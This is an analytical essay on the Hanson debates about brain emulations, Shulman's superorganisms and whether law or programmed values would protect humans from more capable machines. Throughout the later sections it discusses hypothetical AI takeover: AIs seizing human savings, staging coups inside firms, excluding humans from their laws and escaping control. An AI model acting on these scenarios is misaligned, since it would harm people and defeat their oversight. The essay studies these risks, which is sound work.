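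If scanning comes last, the change is more abrupt. Progress in scanning is also fairly gradual, but the industry is small, so one large investment could surprise everybody. A single successful scan could supply billions of copies, which might fill most jobs before anyone scanned a second person.

Cell modelling is the worst technology to have ready last, because progress in it may depend on unpredictable insights. In the example above, if the models arrive 28 years after everything else was ready for a billion-dollar emulation, the first emulation costs $60,000 a year when it arrives, and whoever has it can immediately run enormous numbers of copies. Hanson therefore complained that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was spending at least $40 million on special brain-like chips. Faster hardware made it less likely that computing would be the last technology to be ready.

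This is a good argument, and the closest Hanson came to describing a local takeoff of his own. He conceded the same danger at Jane Street in 2011.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman thought that even a gradual arrival of emulations could end with very few groups in control. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

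A firm could save an emulated lawyer at peak performance, then start a fresh copy for each short task, let it work for an hour and delete it. The firm would lose no time to tiredness, boredom or sleep, and Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. The firm could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. Copies that cared about their own survival would want to escape, while members of a superorganism would accept deletion. If owners keep adding emulations until wages barely cover the rent on their hardware, a group that is even modestly more productive can price the others out.

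Deletion would also keep the copies loyal, since none would live long enough to change its mind. A state could staff its army and police with them. It could even accept a war that killed 90% of its inhabitants, because it could replace them. But Shulman also thought rival states could enforce treaties by setting up joint inspection teams of copies and regularly resetting them to a saved state, so that no inspector could carry home military secrets.

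Hanson replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, after someone on LessWrong had wondered why he never mentioned the paper. He observed that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. He added that groups can coordinate without sharing values and often coordinate badly even when they do share them. He doubted that a mind's values are stored in a small separate file that its owner can copy into every part of a large system. He also argued that a firm that used only short-lived copies of one emulation would learn less, because it could not easily merge what different copies had learned into one mind.

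He also thought ordinary property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Before a copy is made, the original can agree on what resources the copy will get, and that the copy's life will end when it can't pay for more. Hanson accepted that there would be some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thought this willingness fell far short of devotion to a superorganism.

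Hanson and Shulman were closer on this point than Hanson's tone suggests. Shulman's definition of a superorganism requires only that members be willing to sacrifice themselves, for whatever reason, and a copy that honours a contract to die nearly meets it. Hanson was more convincing on scale, since an advantage for bigger teams does not imply a single worldwide team. But Shulman's path to a world government also included treaties between separate superorganisms, which Hanson did not address.

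### The race by late 2026

AI has moved far faster than Hanson's estimate implied. Language processing would reach human level around 2093 at Cardie's rate and around 2196 at Kautz's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. Todd's own March 2025 forecast, which many people had accused of buying into company leaders' hype, was also too cautious in its figures for the end of 2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

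Physical work has lagged, as Dollar's answer suggested it would, but by less than two thousand years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, the more cautious of two forecasters in the debate, expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Hanson's main mistake was assuming that only emulation lets people copy a brain's abilities without understanding how they work. He wrote that ordinary AI requires people to understand whole brains well enough to replace them. Engineers who build language models understand the network's small parts and its training procedure, but not most of what the trained network does. They too copy abilities they can't explain, but from text instead of brain tissue.

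A copy of this kind is less faithful than an emulation. In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. Most jobs don't require such memories, so the less faithful copy is enough for them.

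Hanson seems to have largely kept his view in later writing. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* he noted the excitement about rapid progress in AI, compared it to earlier bursts and kept his bet. After publishing *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on a society of emulations, he wrote that even if emulations took many centuries to arrive, they would still come before human-level AI of the usual kind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019, he still thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk.

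Brain emulation has advanced too, though it is nowhere near emulating a human brain. In September 2026 Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* that it had helped map the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish maps at roughly $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

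A map is also much less than an emulation. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but leaves out how strong each connection is, how long signals take and the electrical properties of each cell. Within days of the release, people were posting videos said to show the fly's brain playing computer games. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement, and some relied on flexible software trained on top of the map.

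Lifelike movement alone is little evidence that a brain has been accurately emulated. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

A model presented at a neuroscience meeting in November 2026 offers better evidence, because its builders compared its neural activity with that of living flies. According to Xu (2026), in *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fly's Movements* (in Chinese), the builders linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and also linked thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors to their neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, its neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed patterns like those in living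 flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, estimates roughly when emulations could arrive. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he would expect a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Hanson's 2008 guess of two to six decades, or 2028 to 2068, is therefore still reasonable. But ordinary AI arrives first even on the slower of two recent forecasts. Erdil's median date for AI automating all work is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the other forecaster in that debate, expects superintelligence in 2027.

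If human emulations do follow, cell modelling may be the last technology they need to arrive, which is the order Hanson liked least. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using simplified neurons, and AI is making brain maps cheaper by tracing the neurons. But nobody can yet work out from a map how the cells behave, or predict when that will be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual cells to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future.

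## Friendly AI or good law?

Whichever kind of machine mind came first, people would eventually have to live alongside minds more capable than their own. The Singularity Institute wanted to make this safe by giving the first such machine the right goals, while Hanson wanted people and machines to share laws that both had reason to keep.

### The case for goals

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out the Institute's position in a book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Hanson quoted a central passage in a reply printed in the same book, which a LessWrong writer later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared AIs that surpass people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy. They argued that people could not negotiate with such AIs, because people would have nothing to offer that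 the AIs couldn't produce better themselves. Even without being hostile, the AIs might destroy people and what they value as a side effect of pursuing something else, unless somebody had programmed them to preserve what people value.

Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore wanted AIs to have a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, which is a rule that scores how good each outcome is. They also wanted AI progress to slow down until researchers knew how to write a stable and desirable utility function. Getting most human values right might not be enough. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes Yudkowsky's example of a machine that doesn't care about novelty and fills the solar system with minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever.

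The prospect of foom makes work on friendly AI urgent. If the first AI to improve itself ends up stronger than everyone else combined, nobody can correct its goals afterwards, so its programmers have to get them right before they run it.

### Living with strangers

Hanson had described his alternative in October 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*. He asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that people could easily kill. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, about two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what makes strangers safe to live with.

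Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear robbery or murder. They wouldn't look for a country full of sickly fools, or choose one by how its citizens answer surveys about values. A retiree would care less about earning, but still about robbery. Hanson thought people would be like the worker until robots became vastly more capable than them, and like the retiree after that. He wanted robots to settle disputes by law in both periods, and thought their other preferences mattered much less.

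A commenter objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other values too. This is fair, but a legal system also works on people who don't value the law. A thief leaves a car alone if he expects the punishment to outweigh the value of the car. Deterrence only requires that he has something to lose. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that several writers expect AIs to acquire resources because resources are useful for nearly any goal. People who fear AI usually make this argument, but it also supports Hanson's position. Although such an AI has a reason to steal, it also has a reason to avoid losing what it owns.

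### Savings, bequests and Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a paper on the singularity that a powerful AI with the wrong values would probably bring disaster. For example, it might care about scientific progress but be neutral about whether humans exist. In April 2010 Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that this worry reflected "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He could find only three reasons to fear robots, all of them familiar reasons for fearing foreigners.

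The oldest reason to want robots to share our values is fear of strangers. Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people like themselves, but trade, contracts and treaties now work between people who have little in common. Another reason is that rich newcomers may outbid everyone else for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Different values help in this case, since robots that prefer mountains won't bid for sea views. The last reason is fear of war and theft. Hanson took this seriously, but he thought people had reduced both by learning to make binding commitments and to monitor one another's important acts, neither of which depends much on sympathy.

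After readers misunderstood him, Hanson added that he thought robots could be dangerous and that their values made some difference, but he wanted people to worry about other things first. He thought people and robots should live intermingled, so that alliances would include both, and that robots should keep the peace among themselves with the same institutions they use with people.

Hanson gave a more specific proposal in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a summary of a longer comment he wrote for a journal. He treated conflict with superintelligence as a conflict between generations. Older people have always feared that stronger, younger people would neglect them and abandon their values. In modern economies they deal with neglect by saving for retirement. Hanson thought they could deal with changing values by leaving money to descendants who keep certain loyalties. Compound interest would give them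 a lot to offer, since $1,000 left at 5% grows to about $17 million in 200 years. He admitted that courts enforce few such conditions today, because people dislike being controlled by the dead. But he thought strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts was easier and safer than trying to prove that no future mind would ever have bad values.

Suppose a retired bus driver has $200,000 in shares and no skill that anyone will pay for. The machine economy doubles every three months, and her shares keep pace with it. After two years, or eight doublings, they are worth 256 times as much, about $51 million. Her neighbours are AI firms that could outwit her easily and would invest the money better than she does. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the obvious calculation, that they will take her property if it is worth more than the cost of taking it plus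 whatever she might produce with it. (Its author had doubted Hanson's claim about law, but came round to it somewhat.)

Hanson's argument also gives the other firms a selfish reason to stop one of them from robbing the driver, because they hold their own property under the same law. If a firm can rob her because she is weak, every AI that might one day be weaker than its neighbours has to worry about its own savings. It will lend less, sign fewer long contracts and spend more on guards.

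Let g be what the machines would gain by seizing all human savings, L what they would lose if they stopped trusting one another's property rights, and p the chance that the seizure causes this loss. Leaving aside the cost of the seizure itself, it pays when

g > p × L.

If humans own 2% of the world's wealth and a collapse of trust would cost the machines 40%, seizing human property pays only if p, the probability that it causes such a collapse, is below 5%. Owning little makes humans a less tempting target, which supports Hanson's argument. But the argument then depends on p, which would be close to zero if the machines could rob humans without losing trust in one another.

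### Can machines leave humans out?

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers objected that humans may have too little to offer such powerful AIs, and that the AIs may have little reason to respect human law. The second objection matters more, because the bus driver doesn't need to offer anything if the law protects what she owns. Chalmers pointed to what has happened when one human society invaded another. He concluded that Hanson's approach still requires AIs to have values within some suitable range.

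Chalmers also doubted that the gap between humans and AIs would resemble the gap between generations. Hanson had cited the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade, as one of several trends that would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that this comes to only 90 points in 300 years, whereas he was concerned with minds as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. At three points per decade, people score on average nine points higher than those born thirty years before them. Unlike the driver, retired people can still understand most of what younger people do with their money.

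*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point. Even if AIs kept a rule of law among themselves, they could leave humans out of it, as humans left out the dodo. Until fairly recently, humans didn't even respect the property of people from other cultures. This is strong evidence against relying on law among AIs to protect humans. European states seized land abroad for centuries while enforcing property law at home, without causing their own landowners to panic.

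Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, defends a position close to Hanson's in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that secure property is a focal point, meaning that people respect it because each expects the others to, and that it doesn't depend on affection or shared values. Hunter-gatherers often forced good hunters to share their catch through ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder, so respect for property can't simply be part of human nature. If that's right, AIs wouldn't need human nature to respect property. But the example also shows that intelligent beings can settle on different rules.

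A related proposal is to give AIs more to lose from conflict. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, argues for giving AIs basic private law rights, because trade creates great value over time and violence destroys it. It presents these rights as a necessary foundation for other rules and accepts that catastrophic conflict could still occur. The proposal fits Hanson's advice to put people and machines under the same institutions, and would make it harder to rob humans as a separate class.

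The machines might also harm humans without breaking any law. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needs it and charge newcomers the market price. Ten billion humans would have one in every ten thousand votes. The commenter added that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth. That would ruin anyone living on a fixed pension, though the bus driver's shares might survive. Hanson had recognised the voting problem in 2009, when he wrote that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn its laws. Protecting property also wouldn't help people who reach this period without any.

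Hanson's later post "An Outside View of AI Control" raises a further difficulty. In the text reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of his posts, he accepts that wars and revolutions may become more frequent in proportion to how fast the economy doubles. If a revolution now destroys a country's savings once a century, or about once every seven doublings, then at one doubling every three months it would happen about every 20 months. A person with 20 years left to live would go through twelve of them. Hanson answered that people who don't speed up need allies who do, such as emulations. That may be right, but it makes retirement in the machine economy much less secure than *Prefer Law to Values* suggested.

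### Who would be in control

Hanson used the same comparison with generations in his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon. When he quoted their warning, he replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and argued that little else had to change. In his account, human capacities have grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster whenever capacities did. Since lifetimes have not become shorter, people now live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they dislike.

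Hanson called people who want to prevent this "value totalitarians", by analogy with rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He thought their plan required AI with a transparent design to be an early and efficient kind of AI. Then either every team would have to agree to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use them and stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible, and was wary of the concentrated power needed even to try. But he allowed that the plan was among the options people should consider.

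The LessWrong writer who reposted the comment objected that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant wouldn't be a reason to treat it like a child. The writer also rejected the idea that choosing an AI's values is brainwashing, since whoever builds an unfriendly AI has determined its values too. Other replies pointed out that past generations have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents, and that emulations would start with human values while other AIs would not. The last point limits the comparison with children most, because parents try to preserve a resemblance that already exists, whereas the designers of an AI first have to create it.

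Hanson's worry about concentrated power is still reasonable, but how much weight it deserves depends on how AI takes off. If one AI is going to overpower everybody, power will be concentrated whatever people do, and they can only try to influence its goals. No law would restrain such an AI, because it wouldn't need anyone's trust and police couldn't stop it. If many projects advance together, a team that tries to stop all the others creates the concentration of power it fears.

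Another LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, divides the problem in the same way. Its author agreed that values matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any influence over it. But the author expected the rest of humanity to keep some influence, and argued that people who didn't build an AI can check whether it follows simple rules much more easily than whether it has good values. Company inspectors already face this problem. They can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks is the best one for humanity.

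This is a good argument for law even if machines aren't generous, but it assumes that the rules cover anything a machine might do. In the post's example, people pay a company to make cheap red paint, and the company pollutes their water. Legislators can ban the pollution after they see it, if the first offence isn't fatal and the company can't stop them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a reason to fear even a gradual takeoff. Among many competing AIs, those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values may win. Law can counter this if AIs lose more by breaking it than by obeying it, since the competition is then among law-abiding AIs. But the AIs would also compete to influence the law.

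### Hanson's restatement

Hanson complained that far too many people treated foom as the default future. He never argued that nobody should work on its dangers, a point he repeated in "Foom Update" (2022).

In *AI Risk, Again*, from March 2023, Hanson compared controlling AIs to controlling the people who run large organisations. These leaders take rents, which are benefits for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and competition keeps the rents tolerable. He thought AIs might take two or four times as much and still leave humans rich. If managers now take 5% of a firm's income and AI managers would take 20%, the owners' share falls from 95% to 80%. In an economy that doubles every three months, growth makes up the difference in about three weeks.

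Hanson accepted that AIs would sometimes seize a venture completely, as generals sometimes seize a country, but thought humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the economy. This assumes the coups are independent. If thousands of firms ran copies of the same AI, they might all lose control in the same week for the same reason, even though no single firm was large.

Hanson also thought it was too early to learn much about controlling advanced AI, just as nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. Sotala and Yampolskiy had answered this kind of argument by pointing out that people think it worth studying how to deflect asteroids, although the chance of an impact that threatens civilisation in the next hundred years is probably below 0.1%. This shows that a small risk can justify some work, but Hanson's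 point was that nobody yet knew what advanced AI would be like, whereas astronomers know what an asteroid is like.

That is less true now. In 2023 Hanson wrote that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would be agents with plans of their own. But according to *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), by February 2026 Assadi's employer, Mechanize, was selling leading laboratories environments for reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Laboratories that train AIs this way are building systems that pursue goals. Hanson had said he would rather work harder on controls once there were concrete problems to study, and such systems give researchers something concrete to study.
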